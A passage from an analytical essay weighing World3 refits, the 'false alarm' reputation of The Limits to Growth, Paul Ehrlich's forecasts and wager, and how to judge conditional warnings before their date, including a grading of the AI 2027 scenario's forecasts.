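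Herrington's rate-of-change figures give an early indication that the scenarios diverge from the data on food per person. The figures range from −193 to −342 percent across the four scenarios, and anything below −100 percent means that the model moved in the opposite direction from the data. Herrington cautions that the percentages become very large when the real figure barely moves, so their size means little. But food per person was clearly falling in all four scenarios while the real food supply was still rising.

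Industrial output per person in BAU had also stopped growing by the end of her data, in the late 2010s. Its growth rate differed from the observed rate by −107 or −90 percent, depending on the series, so modeled output was roughly flat while real output kept rising. BAU2 and CT came closer, with growth ranging from a third of the observed rate to slightly above it. BAU's levels were still close to the observed ones because its growth had stopped only recently.

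Nebel and colleagues thought they saw signs of a turn from growth to decline. Industrial output in their World3 run was peaking as they wrote, and they noted that growth in the real production index had slowed, though the index had not reached a turning point. The Human Development Index began to fall in 2019 and its education component in 2021, and the world death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. The Covid-19 pandemic explains much of this. Nebel and colleagues accept that World3 cannot reproduce such short-term events, so those years are poor evidence for or against the model.

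In November 2025 the writer Ugo Bardi, who has long defended the 1972 report, presented the refitted curves as a possible sign that a steep fall was near (Bardi 2025, *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*). Two months later his newsletter published a guest post by Berndt Warm, who had run the refitted model and found that it showed a significant slump in industry in 2025 or earlier (Warm 2026, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*). "However, this slump did not occur," he wrote. Warm suspects that pandemic figures distorted the data from 2020 to 2022 and led Nebel and colleagues to set the resource stock too low.

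Warm changed only the size of that stock and looked for the value at which the model's industrial output best matched world motor vehicle production. The best fit was 1.55 trillion units, compared with 1.3 trillion in the refitted run and 1 trillion in BAU. The rough formula used earlier, with use growing at 4 percent a year, puts the peak of industrial output around 2018 for a stock of 1 trillion, around 2024 for 1.3 trillion and around 2028 for 1.55 trillion. The date keeps moving later because each new fit has to allow for the years without a slump.

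Warm also collected the dates at which earlier versions put the peak. They are his own readings of the graphs.

| Version | Resource stock | Peak of industrial output |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 book | Original | 2010 |
| 1972 book | Doubled | 2025 |
| 1974 technical volume | Original | About 2018 |
| 1974 technical volume | Doubled | About 2035 |
| 2004 edition (BAU) | Original | About 2020 |
| 2004 edition (BAU2) | Doubled | About 2035 |
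| Nebel and colleagues | 1.3 times | 2023 |

Warm tried to confirm his stock of 1.55 trillion resource units with Hubbert linearisation, a method from the oil industry. It plots each year's production, as a share of cumulative production, against cumulative production. If production follows a bell-shaped curve, the points form a straight line that reaches zero at the total that will ever be produced. For coal, oil and gas together, that total is about 2,050 billion tonnes. Calculated separately, it is 250 billion tonnes for China and 1,550 billion for the rest of the world. The last number matches Warm's stock, but it excludes China, and World3's resource units are not tonnes of fuel. Warm admits he does not know whether the two quantities are the same.

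His calculation has other weaknesses. It appeared in a blog post without peer review, it adjusts one parameter to fit one product, and car production can level off for reasons unrelated to resources, such as demand. Still, he checked a dated projection against later data and reported that it had failed, which few writers sympathetic to World3 have done.

The phrase "later and more gradual" comes from *Limits to Growth Update*, a newsletter post that describes Warm's work as a new evaluation of the 1972 report. "Later" is a fair summary, but Warm did not conclude that the decline would be more gradual, writing "I cannot judge." He mentions that Randers expects renewable energy to flatten the curves, but thinks that ageing bridges, railways and buildings, which World3 leaves out, could make the decline steep.

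The March 2026 preprint *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* also discusses the work of Turner, Herrington, and Nebel and colleagues, but its subject is the political values in the scenarios.

The recent figures are mixed. World motor vehicle production peaked in 2017 and, by Warm's figures, again in 2025, with little growth between the two peaks. Because population grew over those eight years, production per person fell. Germany's industrial production has been falling slowly since 2017 or 2018, while China's economy is still growing strongly. Crude oil production reached almost the same maximum in November 2018 and August 2025. China, which accounts for about half of the world's coal use, mined 1.7 percent more coal in 2025 than in 2024. These figures are consistent with a plateau in some industries and regions, but they do not show a worldwide fall in industrial output.

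Warm's data for cereals and meat run to 2023 and show no slowdown in either, although the model's food production slows from about 2015. Fish and seafood may have declined slightly after 2018. Real prices of meat and fish have risen significantly, but cereal prices have not.

Population growth has slowed, as in the model, but the slowdown started after 2017 in the data and around 2010 in the model. Warm's version has the world's population starting to decline around 2030, and a 2025 article on the website Resilience put the standard run's decline in the mid-2030s. A peak near those dates would not by itself confirm World3. In the standard run, population falls because hunger and poor health care raise the death rate. In 2008, Turner extended the trends in real birth and death rates and estimated that the two would meet around 2030, give or take a decade. Population would then stop growing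 because people have fewer children, and at a higher level than the standard run's peak.

Warm also compared vehicle production with three resource stocks and could not tell which fitted best. He expects the figures for 2026 to 2028 to show which does.

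## The claim that the report was a false alarm

Much of the public had long regarded *The Limits to Growth* (1972) as a failed prophecy while researchers were still fitting World3's curves to new data. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, wrote in Project Syndicate about forty years after the book came out that its message was "spectacularly wrong". People who agree with him tend to claim all at once that the book predicted minerals would run out by about 2000, that it predicted collapse by then, that it predicted collapse at all, and that it advised the world to stop growing. Anyone can check these four claims against the 1972 text, and some may be true while others are false.

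### How the reputation formed

The public heard the alarm before the book was published. On 31 August 1971 the Dutch newspaper NRC Handelsblad, which had seen a confidential draft, ran the headline "Disaster threatens the world". The article opened by warning of a huge catastrophe "within a few decades" if people carried on as they were. A writer for Human Progress, a website that documents improvements in living standards, tells this story and also quotes the jacket flap of the first edition. The flap describes dead industry, a catastrophic fall in population and land polluted beyond repair, and ends with "This is the world that the computer forecasts." Although publishers usually write jacket text, and the authors denied that any of their runs was a prediction, buyers saw the flap before they read the book.

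Politicians then took up the message. Sicco Mansholt read a draft of the report shortly before he became president of the European Commission in 1972. He wrote to his predecessor that a future society could not be based on material growth, and proposed heavy taxes on nonessential goods and fiscal penalties for large families. At the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency, the US government published *Global 2000*, which warned of a more crowded and more polluted planet. Carter lost in a landslide to Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against such pessimism.

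Environmental groups cited the reserve table's numbers in calls for conservation, while economists cited them to dismiss the book, first in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, when several of the supposed depletion dates had passed.

### Minerals gone by 2000

Lomborg writes that *The Limits to Growth* predicted the world would run out of twelve resources before 2013: aluminium, copper, gold, lead, mercury, molybdenum, natural gas, oil, silver, tin, tungsten and zinc. His list comes from the book's table, where adding the exponential index to 1970 gives a date before 2013 for exactly these twelve, the last being molybdenum in 2004. Ten of the table's nineteen dates fall before 2000.

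None of these resources ran out. Lomborg points out that oil and gas reserves are larger than in 1970 although the world uses far more of both. Demand for mercury fell so far that by 2000 consumption was down 98 percent and the price 90 percent. Meadows and colleagues had cited mercury's rising price as an early sign of scarcity.

Ugo Bardi defended the report in *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011). He argued that it never told readers to treat its numbers as predictions, and that supporters and opponents seized on those numbers because they were the report's only concrete figures about real resources. He is right about the literal wording. Lomborg also leaves out the table's column that assumes five times the known reserves. By that column, only three of his twelve resources (gold, mercury and silver) would have run out before 2013.

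Even the fivefold column gives poor estimates, though. It has eight of the nineteen resources, including copper, oil and aluminium, running out by the end of 2025, but industry still uses them all.

There is also a good case that the authors invited the misreading. Besides calling the exponential index a "probable lifetime", they opened their pages on resources with a passage from another publication saying that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century. This is the closest the book comes to a prediction about minerals in 2000, and it concerns shortage, not exhaustion. The pages on pollution open with a borrowed statement that the biosphere's habitable life should be measured "in decades rather than in hundreds of millions of years". In the introduction the authors ask whether U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, was right that less than a decade remained to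 bring global trends under control. They did not adopt any of these time limits, but someone who skimmed the book in 1972 could easily have concluded that disaster was near.

### Collapse by 2000, and collapse at all

The text gives almost no support to the claim that the authors expected collapse by 2000. Their first conclusion runs to 2072. They even ask whether there are enough resources to develop "the 7 billion people expected by the year 2000", so they thought the world would still be growing then, and faster than it did. (The actual population was about 6 billion.)

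The Limits to Growth did predict a "desperate land shortage" before 2000, and Human Progress is right to criticize that forecast. Lomborg gives 1.5 billion hectares in use around 2013, when the world had about 7 billion people. That is roughly 0.2 hectares each, half of what the forecast assumed each person needed. He also counts 4.2 billion hectares of usable land, a billion more than the book did. The forecast was conditional, so it was not technically wrong, but it was a poor guide. The book itself later notes that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield grain, was already raising harvests in poor countries, so the forecast's condition about land per person was already ceasing to hold.

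*The Limits to Growth* did predict collapse, but only if nobody deliberately limited growth. Its main finding, printed in italics, is that the basic behaviour of the world system is exponential growth "followed by collapse". People who remember the book as predicting collapse are right about its central claim, but they tend to forget the condition.

### The advice to end growth

The Limits to Growth advised limiting population and capital. It could find no set of policies that avoided collapse as long as both were left to "seek their own levels". The Club of Rome's summary of the book presents this advice as a message of hope, since people who limit themselves and their material production could live on earth indefinitely.

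Lomborg describes the goal as a society stabilised "at a significantly poorer level", with people forced to have fewer children. The first part is wrong for most of the world, because average income in the stabilised run levels off at three times the 1970 average, but right for the United States, where income was already well above that level. The runs set how many children people have but do not specify how a government would bring that about, by force or otherwise.

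The strongest objection in Human Progress is that a world that stopped growing in 1972 would never have had cheap solar panels, lithium-ion batteries or shale gas. The Limits to Growth counted on large improvements in recycling and pollution control, but World3 cannot show whether an economy that only replaces worn-out machines would keep inventing. The same writer notes that the near-standstill of 2020 cut global emissions by only 7 percent. This is consistent with the 1972 runs, in which halting growth without cleaner technology also ends in decline.

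Some defenders reply that people averted the disaster by heeding the warning. Human Progress rejects this because population and output kept climbing. It is plainly right about growth, but the case is less clear for pollution. The same article attributes reductions in pollution to the ban on leaded petrol, filters on chimneys and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone. Governments took these steps in response to scientists' warnings, and they are the kind of pollution control that World3's technology runs assumed. It is doubtful that The Limits to Growth had much to do with them.

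### Paul Ehrlich's famines

Much of the bad reputation of *The Limits to Growth* belongs to another book, *The Population Bomb*, which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published with his wife Anne in 1968. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* quotes the prologue, where he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

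A Los Angeles Times columnist lists several other forecasts he made in speeches and interviews: the United States would ration water by 1974 and food by 1980, Americans born after the Second World War would not live past 50, and he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000.

The death rate is the clearest test of Ehrlich's famine forecast, because the number of hunger deaths depends heavily on what one counts. Meadows and colleagues estimated that malnutrition directly or indirectly caused perhaps 10 to 20 million deaths a year around 1970, or 100 to 200 million in a decade, so under a loose enough definition Ehrlich could have claimed to be right. But he said the death rate would rise, and according to Reason it fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023. Life expectancy rose from 57 to 73 years over the same period.

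Unlike the 1972 report's first conclusion, Ehrlich's forecast had a date, and he said that the deaths would come whatever anyone did. As the Los Angeles Times columnist points out, the forecast therefore cannot be defended as a warning that succeeded because people listened.

In Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, a sympathetic historian calls Ehrlich's warnings overstated but plausible at the time, and places them in a tradition running from Thomas Malthus in 1798 to two bestsellers of 1948. They were less plausible to people who followed the birth rate. Ben Wattenberg argued in the *New Republic* as early as 1970 that it was already falling. After Ehrlich's death, Population Connection (2026), the group he co-founded, printed his answer that the world had not solved the population problem but "financed it with a credit card issued by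 the atmosphere". He had a point, since modern farming depends on fossil fuels, but this claim differs from the one he made in 1968 and gives no date.

### The wager

In 1980 Ehrlich accepted a bet from Julian Simon, the economist who thought copper would never run out. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the bet was on a notional basket containing $200 worth of each. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price was above $1,000 in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was below, Ehrlich would. Simon's side was riskier in theory, since a price can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. By 1990 the basket had lost 58 percent of its value, or about 8 percent a year, and in October Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

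Reason's obituary presents the bet as a consequence of Ehrlich's faith in *The Limits to Growth*, and people often treat the result as a verdict on both books, but it is very little evidence about *The Limits to Growth*. By the rough method used earlier, resources in the standard run start to get more expensive to obtain only around 2009. The authors' separate model of chromium, one of the five metals, likewise has the price staying low for a long time before it climbs. Prices fell by more than half over the decade, which is better than either model allows for, but neither model has prices soaring in the 1980s.

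One decade is also a small sample. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods since 1900. Lomborg says that commodity prices have fallen to about a third of their level 150 years ago. Both can be true if prices usually rise slowly and occasionally fall sharply, in which case Simon was right about the long run but lucky in the decade of his bet.

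### Obituaries and a disputed tribute

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. The environmental news site Mongabay (2026) wrote that his famine forecasts "proved too stark" as farm productivity rose. The *New York Times* called his predictions "premature". The *Los Angeles Times* columnist objected to that word and asked which of the predictions were only early.

The argument resumed when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), one of the most cited scientific journals, published a tribute to Paul Ehrlich on 18 November. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objected that the journal had called him a visionary and given only one paragraph to his most influential book, with the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Bolt (2026) attacked the tribute from the right in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*. These critics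 had a strong case against Ehrlich, based on his forecasts with specific dates and the policies he had recommended.

Critics make the same case against *The Limits to Growth*, although it neither predicts famines by date nor recommends compulsory sterilisation. Reason says the book projected "imminent economic collapse". Human Progress says Ehrlich and the Club of Rome predicted that resources would run out within a few decades. The confusion is understandable, because the book appeared four years after Ehrlich's and shared its worry about population. Ehrlich also became the face of the whole movement, appearing on *The Tonight Show* more than twenty times.

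### Coercive population programmes

The most serious charge against the population alarm is that it hurt people. From 1976 to 1977 the Indian government sterilised more than 8 million people, and officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. The journalist Charles Mann, quoted in the Los Angeles Times column, says that health workers' pay in Egypt, Tunisia, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan depended on how many contraceptive coils they inserted, and that programmes in Mexico, Bolivia, Peru, Indonesia and Bangladesh sterilised millions, often under coercion and in unsafe conditions. China limited most families to one child.

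Critics disagree about how much Ehrlich was to blame for this. Demsas stresses that he wanted Washington to press India into sterilising fathers of large families, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments. In *The Population Bomb* he backed compulsion "if voluntary methods fail". Bolt blames his ideas for both India's and China's policies. The obituary in *Nature*, which the geographer Danny Dorling posted on his website as *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), says more cautiously that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth "also influenced oppressive policies". That seems about right for India, where Ehrlich had argued for something very like the sterilisation campaign but did not cause it. The Indian government had run a family planning programme since the 1950s and chose its own methods.

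Lomborg also blames the fears that *The Limits to Growth* spread for harsh population measures in India and China. The case is weak for India but stronger for China. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argued in 2003 that the core ideas of the one-child policy came from the Club of Rome's work of the early 1970s, which Chinese scientists turned into projections of a population crisis with only one solution. *The Limits to Growth* never proposed such a policy, but a government with the power to impose one could read the model run in which births equal deaths as a target. Human Progress adds that the measures did little to change either country's long-term population path.

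### Hunger, pollution and the four claims

Lomborg and Human Progress make their strongest case on hunger. Meadows and colleagues estimated that a third of the world's people, or about 1.2 billion, were inadequately nourished around 1970. Lomborg reports that the share fell from 35 percent to under 16 percent by about 2013, and Reason gives 8.2 percent for developing countries in 2024, which would be fewer than 700 million people. The number of hungry people therefore fell too, even though the population more than doubled. In the standard run, by contrast, food per person begins to fall.

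The argument from pollution deaths is weaker than it looks. Lomborg says that dirty air, mostly indoors, killed one person in 500 each year in 1900 and kills one in 2,000 today. Each person's risk fell by three quarters, but the population grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion when he wrote, so the total was about 3 million deaths a year in 1900 and 3.5 million in the 2010s. Smoke from stoves is also not one of the long-lived pollutants that World3 tracks. Lead is, so the ban on leaded petrol is better evidence for the optimists. Carbon dioxide is evidence against them, because it reached 380 parts per million around 2005, about five years later than forecast in a graph in the 1972 book.

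The false-alarm story is wrong that *The Limits to Growth* predicted collapse by 2000. It is also wrong that the report predicted minerals would run out by then, though the report is partly to blame for that misreading. The story is right that the report predicted collapse if growth went on unchecked, but nobody can call that a false alarm yet, because the period it gave has 46 years left. The report also recommended ending growth. The world ignored that advice, and most people have been much better off for it in the half-century since.

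## How to judge a conditional warning before its date

The first conclusion of *The Limits to Growth* covers the hundred years to 2072, and many warnings about AI have no date. People who have to decide whether to act on such a warning cannot wait to see how it turns out. How much they can find out earlier depends on what kind of claim it is.

### Predictions, projections, scenarios and warnings

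Climate scientists had to distinguish predictions, projections and scenarios because their simulations run to 2100 and depend on what governments do. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually develop from a particular starting state. A projection is the simulated response to an assumed path of emissions, which the world may or may not follow. A scenario is a plausible and consistent description of how the future may develop, and the IPCC says scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

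A conditional warning is a projection of harm, usually with an unspoken prediction that the condition will hold unless people act.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | World population will peak before 2040 | Population is still growing in 2040 |
| Projection | If resource use grows by 4 percent a year, industrial output will peak around 2018 | Use grows at that rate and output is still rising long after 2018 |
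| Scenario | One way in which growth might end | Proof that the story is impossible or contradicts itself |
| Conditional warning | If nothing changes, industry will collapse by 2100 | Nothing changes and industry has not collapsed by 2100 |

Predictions with a date are the easiest to check. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several that came due. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that a company would have an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he does by the end of 2025, which turned out to be false. Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human was harder to check, because AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others. A third forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. None did, but one miss cannot refute a 60 percent forecast, because such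 forecasts should fail four times in ten. Only a long record of them can show whether the percentages are accurate.

A conditional warning is refuted only if its condition is met and the harm does not occur. If people change course and no collapse follows, the warning remains untested. If they change course and collapse happens anyway, the proposed remedy has failed, but that does not refute the warning.

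In these terms, the runs in *The Limits to Growth* are scenarios, and its first conclusion is a conditional warning, though the words "most probable result" come close to a prediction.

### What can be checked early

Before 2100, readers can assess a warning of the form "if nothing changes, X by 2100" by checking whether the condition still holds, whether events are moving towards X, and whether the mechanism that is supposed to produce X is operating.

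The condition is hard to check because someone has to decide what counts as a change. The IPCC describes a business-as-usual scenario as one with no policies beyond those already in place. The 1972 standard run assumes that the world goes on working as it had for the previous hundred years. Governments passed many pollution laws in those hundred years, so the later ban on leaded petrol could count as a departure from the old pattern or as a continuation of it. If defenders can decide what counts as a change after the warning fails, they can blame any failure on a change.

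The predicted path is easier to judge. A warning about 2100 usually implies figures for earlier years, and if those turn out badly wrong, the warning can be rejected without waiting for 2100. A 1960 paper in *Science* gave 13 November 2026 as the day world population would become infinite, but population growth departed from the predicted curve decades ago. A good match with the path supports a warning much less than a bad match counts against it, as a calculation below shows.

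Researchers check the mechanism by testing whether the parts of the model behave as claimed in cases that have already happened. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a proposed benchmark for climate models, does this by scoring them on recent observed changes and on three past climates, from 127,000, 21,000 and 6,000 years ago. Until now, researchers could test climate projections on new data only decades later, long after better models had replaced the ones that made them. Models that learn from data may train only on records up to 2014, the same cut-off as for the physical models. The benchmark concentrates on the next few decades because observations provide much less evidence about the final warming once the climate has fully adjusted.

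World3 can't be tested against earlier industrial civilisations, but some of its parts can be checked on a smaller scale. Researchers could compare its extraction-cost curve with actual costs in oil regions and mining districts that have used up half or more of their original stock. If costs there rose slowly, or fell because of better technology, the standard run would no longer give a reason to expect collapse, however well its other curves had matched the data so far.

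### Why an early fit is weak evidence

Suppose two scenarios forecast the same index. For this year the first predicts 100 and the second 104, each with a standard deviation of 10, so the true figure should fall within 10 points of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. The figure turns out to be 101.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of that observation if the first scenario is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. If errors follow a bell curve, *x* is the observation, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two forecasts and *σ* is the standard deviation, then:

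likelihood ratio = exp( [(*x* − *m*₂)² − (*x* − *m*₁)²] ÷ 2*σ*² )

The squared distances are 9 and 1, so the exponent is 8 ÷ 200 = 0.04 and the ratio is 1.04. Someone who thought the scenarios equally likely should now give the first one a 51 percent probability.

Decades later, the first scenario predicts 60, the second predicts 110, and the index is 105. The squared distances are 2,025 and 25. The exponent is 10, this time in favour of the second scenario, so the ratio is about 22,000. Even someone who started at 100 to 1 against the second scenario should now be at about 220 to 1 in its favour.

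The expected exponent is the square of the gap between the forecasts divided by 2*σ*². It is 0.08 while the gap is 4 points and 12.5 once the gap is 50. In the early period, it would take nearly forty independent observations to reach odds of 20 to 1. Yearly figures are not independent, because an index that is above its forecast this year will probably be above it next year too. Herrington had this problem with BAU2 and CT, since several of the curves only separate after 2020.

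The large ratio also calls for caution because it depends heavily on the assumed margin of error. If the standard deviation is 20 instead of 10, the ratio falls from 22,000 to 12. World3's runs have no margins of error, so anyone who calculates a ratio for them has to choose one. The ratio also compares only two scenarios. An index of 105 counts against the one that predicted 60, but a third scenario may fit just as well as the second.

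### Warnings that prevent the harm

The sociologist Robert Merton described the "self-defeating prediction" in 1936, a forecast that becomes false because people hear it and change their behaviour. Econlib gives the example of early twentieth-century warnings that population growth would lead to mass starvation, which helped spur the advances in farming that made starvation unlikely.

The example is plausible but hard to verify, because farmers and governments wanted higher yields anyway. Anyone whose forecast failed can claim that people listened, so the claim needs evidence that people changed the thing the warning was about, that the mechanism it described was real and, if possible, that those who did nothing fared worse.

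The warning about the ozone layer is a strong case because scientists confirmed the mechanism and some of the damage before the worst could happen. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards and destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Countries then phased out the manufacture of CFCs under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which changed the condition the warning depended on.

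The year-2000 computer bug is a more doubtful case. Many old programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. Some people concluded that the alarm had been a hoax and others that the repairs had worked. Programmers could test the mechanism more directly than climate scientists can, by setting a computer's clock forward and watching what happened. Programs did fail in those tests, so the bug was real. But Italy and other countries that had done much less to prepare also had little trouble, which suggests that the warnings overstated the damage and that some of the spending was unnecessary.

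### When the answer is always "not yet"

The opposite mistake is to issue a warning that no uneventful year can count against. A claim about a distant date can still be falsified, and uneventful years before that date should lower people's confidence in it.

Suppose that in 1972 someone gave even odds to the claim that industrial output would peak within a hundred years, with each year equally likely if the claim was true, and that output has not yet peaked in 2026. The chance of seeing no peak in those 54 years was 46 percent if the claim is true and 100 percent if it is false, so the probability that the claim is true has fallen from 50 percent to 0.46 ÷ 1.46, or about 32 percent. For someone who started with the same odds but ruled out a peak before 2010, it has fallen to about 43 percent. In both cases, the absence of a peak is evidence against the claim but does not refute it.

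A forecaster avoids this loss by setting a new date whenever the old one passes. Warm's dates for World3's industrial peak moved later from edition to edition, and each move may have been a reasonable response to new data. But an unbiased forecaster's dates should move earlier as well as later. If they only ever move later, the forecaster could have predicted the next move and should already have made it.

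### What to agree on in advance

A judge who wants to be fair to both sides could ask for the following before looking at the data.

1. A measurable condition. "No major change" has to become something like "resource use per dollar of output falls by less than 2 percent a year".
2. Named indicators, with a data source and a date for each. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how easily this goes wrong. Its author predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, thought by the summer that the prediction had clearly fallen, and then found the case more ambiguous than expected.
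3. A margin of error, and a rival forecast. Without a rival there is nothing to compare the fit with. A straight line through past data will often do.
4. The date at which the forecasts separate. A match before that date earns little credit.
5. The results that would change the verdict. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI could match human researchers by about 2027, lists the conditions under which its author would change the grades.
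6. A fixed list of claims. If the forecaster drops some or moves a date, the old version still counts.

Few people who warned of disaster, and few of their critics, have met all of these criteria. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) did badly on the first and third.

### The grading of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, with two co-authors, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and then builds superintelligence, an AI better than the best people at every intellectual task, by the end of 2027. They presented it as a concrete scenario and said they were highly uncertain.

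Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to think about, even if each is unlikely. A story with twenty details, each 90 percent likely given the ones before it, has a 12 percent chance of being entirely true. When the AI 2027 team began writing, the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median. Another member of the team, commenting on the sceptical essay *My AI Predictions for 2027*, put it at about his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about one chance in five that things would go that fast or faster. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, that would refute the scenario's dates, which include many numbers that anyone can check, but not what the team believed.

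Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's predictions in February against data up to the end of 2025. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, so 100 percent means on schedule and 50 percent means half as fast. The average pace across categories of prediction was 58 to 66 percent, or roughly 65. The average across the fifteen individual predictions was 75 percent, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, and they did not want one topic to dominate.

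| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

One of the scores depends on which forecast the graders use. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons grew at 104 percent of the pace in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, but at 66 percent of the pace in the team's published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed both numbers, but a strict judge would hold them to the published graph because that was the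 forecast readers saw.

The lowest score, 17 percent, was for AI's effect on the speed of software research, which the team calls uplift. An uplift of 2 means the work goes twice as fast. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a team member said the score was low mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting level, not because uplift had grown slowly. The team had written the scenario before METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

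In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. Kokotajlo used 75 percent for his own forecast. They also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The benchmark forecast had been one of the slow ones, so part of the rise may come from the change in which predictions were graded. The misses they reported included the scenario's mid-2026 prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects, which had not happened, and the survey they had chosen to measure how much the public thinks about AI, which showed no progress.

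In the scenario, automated coding arrives around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At a fraction *p* of the scenario's pace, it would arrive 21 ÷ *p* months after publication. That is about December 2027 at 65 percent, August 2027 at 75 percent, and March 2028 at 60 percent. These dates assume that the pace stays the same and that the scenario is right about everything in between. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they moved their estimate for the start of the takeoff, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence, to mid-2028.

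The grades show that, over a little more than a year, the measurable parts of the scenario happened at somewhere between two thirds and nine tenths of the forecast speed. Someone who had expected AI to stall in 2025 would have done much worse. But a forecast of steady progress without any takeoff would have made much the same predictions for 2025, so by the likelihood calculation the grades barely favour either forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will match human workers, because they disagree about how much benchmarks show.

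A forecast can also get most of its inputs right and one badly wrong. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on researcher Ajeya Cotra's earlier model of how much computing power advanced AI would need. She came close on company spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient a year. According to the retrospective, the real figure was 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243.

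In *AI 2027*, uplift matters most because the takeoff happens only if AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues now extrapolate it directly, assuming that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at automated coding, the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. But the present level is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In a survey, staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated their own uplift at about 4. With the same doubling time, a starting uplift of 1.04 puts automated coding in the spring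 of 2030, and 4 puts it in the autumn of 2027. We would learn more about the scenario from better measurements of uplift than from another year of revenue figures, because they would test the mechanism.

The grades also do not show whether the AI systems would be dangerous. The same discussion of the February grading includes the objection that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended, until something goes wrong. Some of the qualitative passages that the team marked as correct were easy to get right. The team admitted that its description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when published.

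In August the team clarified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied otherwise, and the members had not agreed on this. The assumption makes their forecasts projections rather than predictions. If governments or companies slow AI down, a late milestone will not count against the team, which is fair as long as they say beforehand what would count as a slowdown. Their dates have at least moved in both directions. They got later during 2025, and then Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

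In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed the scenario's figures for the end of 2026: an uplift of 1.9 for AI software research, annualized revenue of $55 billion at the leading company and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. They gave two time horizons, about three working weeks from the old timelines model and about a year from the new one, so that marker will be hard to use. They doubted that anyone could be highly confident by then about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

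Lunt's (2025) *My AI Predictions for 2027* is a rival forecast that also has a clear date. It predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers and will not substantially speed up software projects. The *AI 2027* team member who had put the scenario at his 80th percentile agreed with most of Lunt's predictions as a median case, so the two forecasts overlap more than their reputations suggest. They still disagree about 2027, and the end of that year is the first date at which the outcome could strongly favor one over the other.

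## The argument that AI warnings will fail as earlier alarms did

Many critics of AI risk do not grade forecasts one at a time. They point to a list of earlier alarms that came to nothing and expect the warnings about AI to join it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

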